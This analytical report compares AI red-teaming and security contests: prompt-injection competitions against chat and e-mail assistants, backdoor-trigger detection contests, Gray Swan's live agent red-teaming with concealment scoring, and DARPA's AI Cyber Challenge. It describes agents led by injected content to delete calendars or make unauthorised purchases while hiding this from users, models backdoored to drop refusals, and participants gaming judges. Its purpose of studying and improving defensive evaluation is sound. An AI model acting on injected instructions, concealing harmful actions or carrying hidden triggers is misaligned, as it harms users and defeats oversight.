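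An organiser could truthfully report a success rate of 4%, 51% or 100% for the attackers, depending on whether they count chats, pairings of an attacking team with a defence, or defences. Attackers got the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%). Teams succeeded at least once in 610 of the 1,186 pairings in those chats (51%), and attackers broke all 44 defences at least once (100%).

The 65 attacking teams tried only about 41% of the 2,860 possible pairings with the 44 defences. The scoring rule counts how many teams broke a defence but not how many tried, so a defence that looked too tedious to attack would keep a high value. Organisers could reduce this problem by requiring each attacker to attempt a random sample of defences.

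### E-mail assistants, 2025

In LLMail-Inject, the SaTML 2025 contest, participants only attacked, and the organisers, most of them at Microsoft, supplied the defences. Participants wrote e-mails to a simulated assistant, and an attempt succeeded if the e-mail got past the defence and made the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. The organisers combined two language models, four kinds of inbox and several defences into 40 challenges. Cash prizes went to teams that solved challenges early and solved those that few others could.

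In the *LLMail-Inject* contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 621 participants in 292 teams made 370,724 submissions between December 2024 and February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences in response to the attacks that had worked and ran a second phase in March and April, which drew another 218 participants and 90,916 submissions.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded, but a team may send hundreds of failed e-mails to one challenge and then reuse what it learned on the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer to measure difficulty by the team success rate, which is the share of teams that eventually solved a challenge out of all those that attempted it. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini with the most complex of the four inboxes, in which the attacker also had to obtain a number from another e-mail.

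| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the text of the e-mail | 60% |
| Marking e-mail text so that the model treats it as data | 53% |
| Detector that monitors the model's internal activity | 44% |
| Second language model as a judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini.

The organisers later ran the judge on 25,323 recorded attacks from the first phase, all of which had triggered the assistant's e-mail tool, and it caught 99.4% of them. But about a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge in the challenge above succeeded. The two results are compatible because many of the recorded attacks came from teams working against a different defence. A buyer who saw only the 99.4% figure would think the judge nearly perfect.

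### A successor in 2026

In March and April 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran Security Arena, a contest described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). Both sides submitted programs built around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences in the results come from what each team added to it. There were 21 attacking and 20 defending programs, plus a baseline from the organisers on each side. Teams practised on ten scenarios and then competed on 21 unseen ones, with at most ten rounds per battle. An attacking program could use the defender's earlier replies to change its approach. Attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 battles in which the defender did not crash, or about 20%. Their success rate ranged from 5.7% against the best defender to 32.2% against the worst.

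Crashes had a large effect on the ranking. The published counts imply that the defender with the 5.7% figure crashed in about half of its battles. The contest had originally recorded each crash as a win for the attacker, and on that count the same team lost about 53% of its battles and came last. The 2017 rules handle this better because they penalised defenders for crashes without rewarding attackers. A classifier that crashed on a photograph got no point for it, and the organisers did not use crashing classifiers to score the attackers.

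The four contests also differ in how many attempts they allow and in who moves last.

| Contest | Who built the defences | Attempts allowed | Who moved last |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Teams | No queries to opponents | Both sides at the same deadline |
| SaTML 2024 | Teams | Free practice, then 50 points per chat | Attackers |
| LLMail-Inject | Organisers | No penalty for failure | Attackers, in each of two phases |
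| Security Arena | Teams | Ten rounds per battle | Both submitted programs, and the attackers adapted during battle |

### Defences that win by refusing

To catch systems like Cedar's, the organisers of SaTML 2024 tested each defence on questions from two existing benchmarks. Teams could test their defences on a sample of these questions, but the final test used a different sample so that teams couldn't fit their filters to it. The organisers set lenient thresholds, and also read the defences and chatted with them. The rules let them disqualify a defence even if it passed the test, for example because it gave only very short answers or stopped answering after a certain number of messages.

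A system can also look secure because it doesn't work properly. In LLMail-Inject, almost no attack succeeded against the open model Phi-3 when the organisers marked the text of a long inbox as data. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not properly read e-mails in that format. They consider the results more realistic for GPT-4o-mini, which stayed useful.

For filters, the equivalent check is a limit on false alarms, which the LLMail-Inject organisers set at 5% for each classifier. When they later tested the defences on 1,000 real workplace e-mails from the Enron collection, the judge wrongly flagged 5.0% and all the defences together flagged 10%, which the organisers call too high for actual use. Nobody beat the combined defences in the second phase, but they might have blocked one legitimate e-mail in ten. That rate is uncertain because the organisers had changed several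 components by then.

In Security Arena, refusing more does not seem to have made the teams' programs much more secure. The median team passed 96.6% of ordinary tasks at the first attempt, and teams' success on these tasks was almost uncorrelated with their success at stopping attacks. But the ordinary tasks came from the practice scenarios, and it is unclear from the records whether the teams used the same versions of their programs in both tests.

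### How many attempts to allow

The number of attempts attackers get can decide the result. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues had three commercial models attack and defend in all nine combinations, across 945 battles. Attackers had won 0.3% of battles after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, and the rate was still rising when the experiment stopped. In a smaller test, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none.

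Organisers have some reason to limit attempts, since queries cost money and real attackers may face limits too. The SaTML 2024 rule penalised attempts without forbidding them. The penalty applied per chat, however, and chats could be long. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats and in about 6% of failed ones, so a penalty per message would have favoured different teams. Attackers could also get around the limit of ten guesses, because some defences reacted differently to the true secret, which let attackers check a guess without using one of their ten.

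If attempts are free, the number an attacker needed is worth reporting. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier, 159 against the internal detector and 506 against the judge. The counts varied widely between teams, but the averages give a buyer a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker may need to get past each defence.

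### Who moves last, and who may revise

In the 2017 contest, attackers and defenders submitted by the same deadline. Before that, three optional development rounds let teams see their scores and improve. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the developers of a baseline defence published their model after the first round. Attackers could then study it in full, while the teams' own defences remained secret. This may partly explain why the best baseline classified only 1.9% of photographs correctly against the attack that was most effective against it.

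SaTML 2024 instead froze the defences before the attacks began. This is harsh on defenders, who in practice can repair a system after an incident, but it measures how a product performs once attackers have had time to study it, which is mostly what a buyer needs to know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences which look strong on fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Part of its evidence came from a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. First prize was $8,000, and the shortest successful entry on each challenge earned $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one.

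Defenders may reasonably revise their defences as long as the attackers get another turn afterwards. If the defenders move last, the final scores show only that they can block attacks they have already seen. LLMail-Inject gave the attackers that second turn, but the organisers had changed at least six things between the phases and cannot tell which of them helped. They could check that the attackers had not become weaker, because the original text classifier caught 60% of the attacks from the first phase and only 43% of those from the second.

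New contests are still needed after attacks have been recorded in earlier ones, because many recorded attacks fail against other models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67% of trials succeeded against the model that the sequences had originally beaten, but only 12% succeeded against the other two models. Attacks from the LLMail-Inject collection transferred better, succeeding 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist such attacks. On earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it.

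### Contests with a planted fault

When attackers fail to break a defence, nobody knows whether it has no weakness or the attackers missed one. Contests on backdoors avoid this problem because the organisers plant the backdoors themselves, so they know what there is to find. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger.

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe such a contest at SaTML 2024. Entrants received several language models that refused harmful requests unless the request contained a secret string, or trigger, which the entrants had to find. The threat model is a dishonest annotator, one of the people whose ratings teach a model which answers are acceptable. By rating answers dishonestly whenever the trigger is present, the annotator can teach the model to drop its refusals for anyone who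 knows the trigger, while it stays safe for everyone else. *Competition Report* contrasts this universal trigger, which works on any harmful request, with the Trojan Detection Challenge that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran in 2023, where entrants looked for specific prompts. The SaTML organisers released the models and data, so later researchers can test new detection methods on models whose triggers are known.

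Organisers who know which string they planted must still decide how to score an entrant who finds a different string with the same effect. Accepting only the planted string measures whether a method recovers the backdoor, while accepting any string that works also rewards entrants who found an ordinary weakness of the model. It seems best to publish both scores, and to include some clean models so that a method loses points for reporting backdoors that aren't there. Another limitation is that organisers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a real saboteur may hide a different kind.

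Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge at SaTML 2026 instead had to repair language models that contained backdoors, with limited access to data or knowledge of the trigger. The organisers released one set of models for development in November 2025 and another for the test in February 2026, so a repair that worked only on the first set would not help. The *Call for Participation* also asks that a repaired model stay good at its normal task. Otherwise, an entrant could remove any backdoor by making the model useless.

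## Running a public red-teaming contest against live models

In a live red-teaming contest, the organisers let members of the public attack working AI models and pay them for the failures they find. Companies supply the models and often part of the prize money, and contestants submit only attacks, not defences. The organisers mostly want a large collection of attacks that worked on models people actually use.

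The format drew wide attention in August 2023 with the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Visitors had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests, puts the number of participants at roughly 2,500. Fifty minutes is enough for a newcomer to find an easy failure, but too short for sustained work on a model that is hard to break. Later contests moved online and lasted for weeks.

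Two of these contests have detailed published results. Both ran on Arena, the contest website of Gray Swan, a security company that Carnegie Mellon University researchers started. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest against AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a customer database. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that covered only indirect prompt injection.

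### The procedure, step by step

1. Recruit companies to supply models and sponsors to pay for prizes. In 2025, participants attacked 22 models from eight companies, some of them not yet released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sponsored the contest, together with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An early announcement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, promised over $130,000, and the final pool was $171,800, so organisers can evidently announce a contest before all the money is in place.
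2. Write the target behaviours. Each one needs a job for the agent, rules the agent must follow, a goal for the attacker and a test of success. In one 2025 scenario, a user asks a calendar assistant to find a sporting event for the weekend. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant delete all of the user's events for 2025.
3. Build simulated tools. The calendar assistant can call programs that search for events or delete them, but these programs only return text and no real calendar exists. The search returns seven events, and the participant writes the description of the last one.
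4. Open the contest in waves. Gray Swan released new behaviours every week for four weeks, so that latecomers could still win something. In the later contest, the organisers first ran a pilot wave with four behaviours and left it out of the published success rates. Participants saw the models under made-up names, which differed from person to person, so they couldn't easily choose targets by reputation.
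5. Judge attempts automatically and let people appeal to a human. In the calendar scenario, a program can check whether the agent called the deletion tool with the right dates. Where somebody has to read the reply, three language models vote. Participants in 2025 could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger model and then to experts at UK AISI.
6. Remove duplicates, so that one attack sent a hundred times does not count as a hundred attacks.
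7. Choose among the remaining successes and store them, with the simulated tools and the judges, as a benchmark.

The last step, rerunning contest attacks on other models, is cheap. Zou and colleagues put its computing cost at around $1,000, under 1% of the prize money.

### Participants also attack the judge

Prizes depend on the judge's verdict, so a participant gains as much from fooling the judge as from fooling the agent. Zou and colleagues manually reviewed some accepted attempts and found several that broke the spirit of the rules. One target behaviour was writing in French, which the agent's instructions forbade. The judge accepted a reply that repeated a single French word, similar to its English equivalent, a hundred times. Another target behaviour was knowingly overcharging for insulin. Some participants instead deceived the agent into thinking the price was lawful, which is a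 different and arguably less serious failure.

Some of these mistakes came from weak judges, and others from cases that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria. Zou and colleagues recommend testing more before a contest opens and giving the judge examples of attempts that meet the criteria only technically. Deciding early who hears appeals also helps. Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as a second judge on 2 April, four days before the contest closed.

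The appeals process corrects only wrongful rejections, because participants have no reason to challenge a decision to accept their own invalid attacks. Organisers therefore need to check a random sample of accepted attempts themselves, preferably before they pay out.

### The 2025 contest and its benchmark

Almost 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and the judges confirmed over 62,000 violations. Participants got at least one violation from every model on every behaviour.

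These counts imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7%. Their rate is per user session, and a session can presumably contain many attempts. By their measure, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions such as unauthorised purchases, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. An organiser who tests agents only through the chat window would miss most of this vulnerability.

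To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, Zou and colleagues first re-scored the successful attacks with a stricter judge, a language model instructed to give a low score when in doubt. They then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, producing 4,700 attacks over the 44 behaviours. The maximum for 22 models was 4,840, so nearly every combination had five suitable attacks.

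The benchmark covered 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. After one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. After ten attacks, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, for instance, is much larger than GPT-4o but was not proportionately more robust.

Zou and colleagues planned to publish test cases but keep the leaderboard private and refresh it with attacks from future contests. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test and keeps a collection of proven attacks away from criminals.

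The benchmark became outdated even though it was kept secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave the model's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Anthropic was still using ART for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to VentureBeat. A few months later, when the collection was less than a year and a half old, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Anthropic had replaced it because the attacks hardly worked on Claude models any more.

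### The indirect prompt injection contest

The replacement came out of the second contest, whose designers added a condition that earlier contests had mostly lacked. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Since people rarely read the long record of an agent's actions, Dziemian and colleagues reason that a user who sees a normal reply will probably accept the damage as legitimate.

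The 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent.

| Setting | Scenarios | What the agent does | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Calls tools for shopping, health care, finance and similar tasks | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Edits software and runs commands | 2.51% |

In most scenarios, one judge was a program that checked for the harmful action, and the other was a language model that scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with 7 as the threshold. The organisers chose this threshold based on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

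In a contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models, excluding duplicates. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as unsuccessful. The success rates range from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

| Model | Successful attempts | Attacks kept for the benchmark |
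|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 344 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 211 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 44 |

The concealment rule changes these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions passed the second judge, so its published 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published rate, but about eight times as vulnerable when all harmful actions are counted. The second comparison probably matters to users too, because an agent that empties someone's calendar has harmed them even if it mentions what it did.

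Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to an attacker with a single message, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely do. But this argument accounts only for what the participants knew, not for their skill or the time they had, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the contest closed.

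A later experiment by OpenAI makes the claim hard to defend. The company built a replica of the contest and used GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, against GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the human red-teamers' success rate at 13%. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that even skilled people with full information had missed a lot.

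The restriction to a single message also matters. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, a network equipment company, tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. An organiser who can run only one format should pick the one that matches how people will use the agent.

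### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and behaviour, 2,679 in all. They then tested these on the 13 contest models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. Of the attacks run on each model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

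Attacks mostly transferred from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An organiser with a limited budget therefore has a reason to steer participants towards the most robust models, where successful attacks are rarer but more likely to work on other models. The exact percentages could easily change in another contest, because only 44 attacks came from Opus.

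The composition of the collection affects the scores too. Newcomers have an advantage because, unlike the contest models, they face no attacks that people developed against them. At least half of the attacks developed against Opus worked on it again, so they make up about a third of the roughly 67 that succeeded against it. The advantage is too small to explain the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro, at 16%. Without the 344 attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate would be at least 37%, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be at most 18%. Still, it would be better to leave out the attacks developed against a model when comparing it with others, which Dziemian and colleagues chose not to do.

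### Who receives the attacks

A contest leaves its organisers with thousands of working attacks on products in daily use. The table below shows how Gray Swan divided them. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | The full contest data |
| Partner companies | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
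| The public | The scenarios and judging programs, and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that worked on no closed model |
| Anyone who asks | A test on the full benchmark, which Gray Swan runs |

CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests and advise on future contests. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the companies receive some of the attacks to train defences, and that the benchmark stays sound because they don't receive the rest.

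A partner company that uses everything it is entitled to can train on almost half the benchmark. For Anthropic, its own three models and the four open-weight models are the source of 1,294 of the 2,679 benchmark attacks, or 48%. The equivalent share for OpenAI is 46%.

This matters when interpreting the results published since. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic's own report on the model. On the new benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to the data can't fully explain Claude's lead, since OpenAI and Meta were also partners in the contest, but it may explain part of the improvement from one Claude model to the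 next. Gray Swan could test this by publishing two scores for each model, one on attacks that its developer has received and one on attacks that it hasn't.

Participants may also want to know how their attacks will be used. In its rules for the 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, Gray Swan says that it does not train its defences on the attacks. Forbes BiH later reported in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train its automated attacker and a filter it sells. The two statements may refer to different contests. An organiser can avoid this doubt by listing every permitted use in the rules before anyone enters.

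### The October 2026 contest

Gray Swan planned to update the benchmark every quarter with new contests. On 20 October 2026 it relaunched Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which all develop models and have an obvious interest in the outcome.

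Results from this contest may not be comparable with those from earlier contests. For the previous contest, the organisers asked companies to switch off any filters they had placed around their models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public Arena now offers only models with guardrails, while vetted participants sometimes attack unprotected models in private contests. If the guardrails include those filters, a lower attack success rate would not show that the models themselves had improved.

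The bigger difficulty may be finding participants. In 2024, the best red-teamer on Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), for example, also required conventional hacking skills. The community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. The new Arena has practice challenges for beginners that stay open between contests, and certificates that participants can show to employers.

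On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website with 17 benchmarks, including one on indirect prompt injection. The company says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. The launch announcement includes no results from the October contest.

### What each kind of prize buys

Participants collect the kind of data that the prizes reward, so choosing the prizes is part of designing the benchmark. Gray Swan divided the 2025 prize pool of $171,800 into five parts.

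| What the prize rewarded | Amount | What the organisers get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the most behaviours | $86,000 | People who keep going across many models and scenarios |
| Each break, as a share of a fixed pool | $45,000 | A large number of successes, including from people with no chance of a top place |
| Being first to break every behaviour of a wave on one model | $25,800 | Fast, skilled work on each model, and a record of how long it resisted |
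| Finding harmless requests that agents refuse | $10,000 | Evidence of agents that are safe only because they refuse too much |
| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 | New participants |

A prize for the first break tends to yield few attacks of high quality. Once somebody claims it, nobody else has a reason to look for another weakness, so the organisers learn that one exists but not how many there are. Such a prize also favours people who can be at their computers when a wave opens.

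Paying participants by the number of breaks yields far more data, but much of it is repetitive. Under the 2025 rules, a participant could score once for each behaviour on each model, up to 968 breaks in total. The quickest way to a high score was to find one attack that worked and adapt it to the other behaviours and models. This helps an organiser learn how well attacks transfer, but shows little about how many different weaknesses exist. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The duplicate check removed only exact copies, so changing a single character was enough to pass it.

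Such repetition can do harm if developers train on the results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the output of two automated attack tools, which had produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Against new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection was compromised in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The test was small and used tasks chosen because they were easy to break, but the pattern held in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the larger collection contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks, and they built a system that gives an attack tool an extra reward for each new technique. A contest could do the same by sorting successful attacks by technique and paying for the first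 of each kind. LLMail-Inject did something similar by giving a bonus for challenges that few teams had solved.

Prizes for the shortest successful attack, like those in the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, encourage people to remove whatever an attack doesn't need. That probably makes it easier to see why the attack works and to spot duplicates. But the results may not resemble what real attackers write, since they have no need to be brief.

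Organisers can also discourage attempts without meaning to. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, doesn't penalise failed attempts in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, but it can use participants' success rates to break ties. A careful participant will therefore avoid attempts that are unlikely to succeed, which are also the most likely to turn up something new. Stormrae goes further by selling credits for its contest, with 70% of the revenue going into the prize pool. By its own count, 14,959 people sent 64,526 messages to a single agent, about four each, and five of them succeeded. In Gray Swan's second contest, where attempts were free, participants averaged 585 each. The targets differed, so the success rates aren't comparable, but four messages are too few to learn how an agent responds.

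### Recruiting for language and culture

Cash prizes alone attract people who are good at winning contests. In the indirect prompt injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers automatically classified only 1,550 attempts, well under 1%, as relying on languages other than English or on switching between languages. An open contest with cash prizes therefore provides little evidence of how a model behaves in Thai or Tamil.

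In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias, both in English and in their own languages. The organisers recruited people more for their close knowledge of a language and society than for their technical skill. This suits the subject, because someone who grew up in a region may easily recognise a stereotype about it or its ethnic groups that even the best attacker on Arena might miss.

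A program can check whether an agent deleted a calendar, but Vietnamese readers have to judge whether a Vietnamese sentence is demeaning, and they may disagree with each other. An organiser who copies the Singaporean design should therefore recruit several judges per language, and paying them may well cost more than the prizes. The judges should score the same replies separately, and the organiser should publish how often they agree.

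## Offering prizes for working systems and for new benchmarks

Some organisers offer prizes for building something new, such as a complete system or a benchmark, whereas red-teaming contests pay for individual failures. Entries can take months or years to build, so the organisers have to consider who can afford to enter and who will maintain the winning work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Teams built programs that find security flaws in open-source software and repair them without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call it the largest contest so far for such systems. They come from the finalist teams and the organisers, so they know the contest well but have a stake in its reputation.

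The competition began with 42 teams. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers copied five real projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and planted artificial flaws in the copies so that, as in the backdoor contests, they knew what there was to find. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found a real bug in the database engine SQLite. The seven best teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems. To accept the money, they had to agree to release those systems as open source after the final.

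The semifinal rules also disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them, because a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the evidence from all teams. This is also a stricter test, because a patch that blocks only the one input its author knows will probably fail against a rival's input.

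Between January and March 2025 the organisers held trial rounds among themselves and then three unscored rounds with the teams. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers and the teams both found faults in these rounds that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours while their makers had no access to them. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others a single change to it. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on older flaws, because a language model might have seen the originals in training. They also sent the systems 13 warnings of the kind automatic code checkers produce, five of them false, and asked which were right.

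| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the proof, patch and warning for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three kinds of submission earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the last minute. A system that immediately made every kind of submission for one flaw could earn 16 points, only 2 of them for finding it. Patching a flaw carried three times the weight of finding one (DARPA, 2025).

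Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for the whole task. If $r$ is the share of its submissions that were accurate, the deduction was negligible at $r = 0.9$, 6% at $r = 0.5$ and 13% at $r = 0.4$. These values fit the multiplier

$$m(r) = 1-(1-r)^4.$$

Under this formula, a team with ten accurate submissions that adds one wrong guess loses less than 0.01% of its score. The penalty stays small until a team makes many wrong guesses. The organisers wanted to leave room for experiments while discouraging spam, but the third-placed team, Theori, still submitted many bad patches. Only 31.7% were accurate, and the team lost 16.3 points.

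| Team | Final score | From proofs | From patches | Points already deducted for errors | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | – |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | – |
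| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | – |

Without any deductions, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. The penalty therefore moved Theori out of second place and reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

### What the final measured

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it, so some accounts still use the lower rates of 77% and 61%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the announcement describes it as a share of those identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

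A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so these rates don't measure what a buyer would get from one system. The improvement since the semifinal is also hard to interpret because the organisers changed the software, the budgets and the rules.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success, meaning any accepted proof, patch, verdict or bundle. It gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, which implies around 2,360 successes, far more than the 54 distinct flaws. Many must have been repeats. Lacrosse, for instance, generated over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed.

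Dividing the same spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 for each, but this overstates the cost for one system because seven teams worked on the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent roughly $103,000, using 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model credit. It earned 171 points for patching, which required at least 29 successful patches, so it spent at most about $3,600 per patch. This may still be cheaper than human experts, but it is more than twenty times the headline figure.

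The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Trail of Bits' system went inactive after the third of the seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and Team Atlanta gained most of its lead after that. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

Zhang and colleagues later tried standard tools on the same flaws under ideal conditions. Fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, repaired 33 when the researchers gave it the proofs. They conclude that a system that only applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest still produced real advances, since the teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. But a score reflects both how advanced a system's techniques are and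 how reliably it runs, and organisers who want to separate the two could enter a simple baseline system of their own.

A patch can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. For example, it may stop the crash but leave the underlying flaw, or change the program's behaviour in a way no test covers. In the later experiment, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks. The contest did not evaluate this kind of correctness, so a maintainer might refuse some of the 43 successful repairs.

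### What became of the systems

Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) reports that all seven had done so by September. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still largely unusable outside the original teams, because they had been built for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new project without that environment. Four of the seven teams had added a standalone version or a guide to running their system locally, and Trail of Bits' version runs on a laptop. But no team had built its system so that researchers could combine parts of it with another team's.

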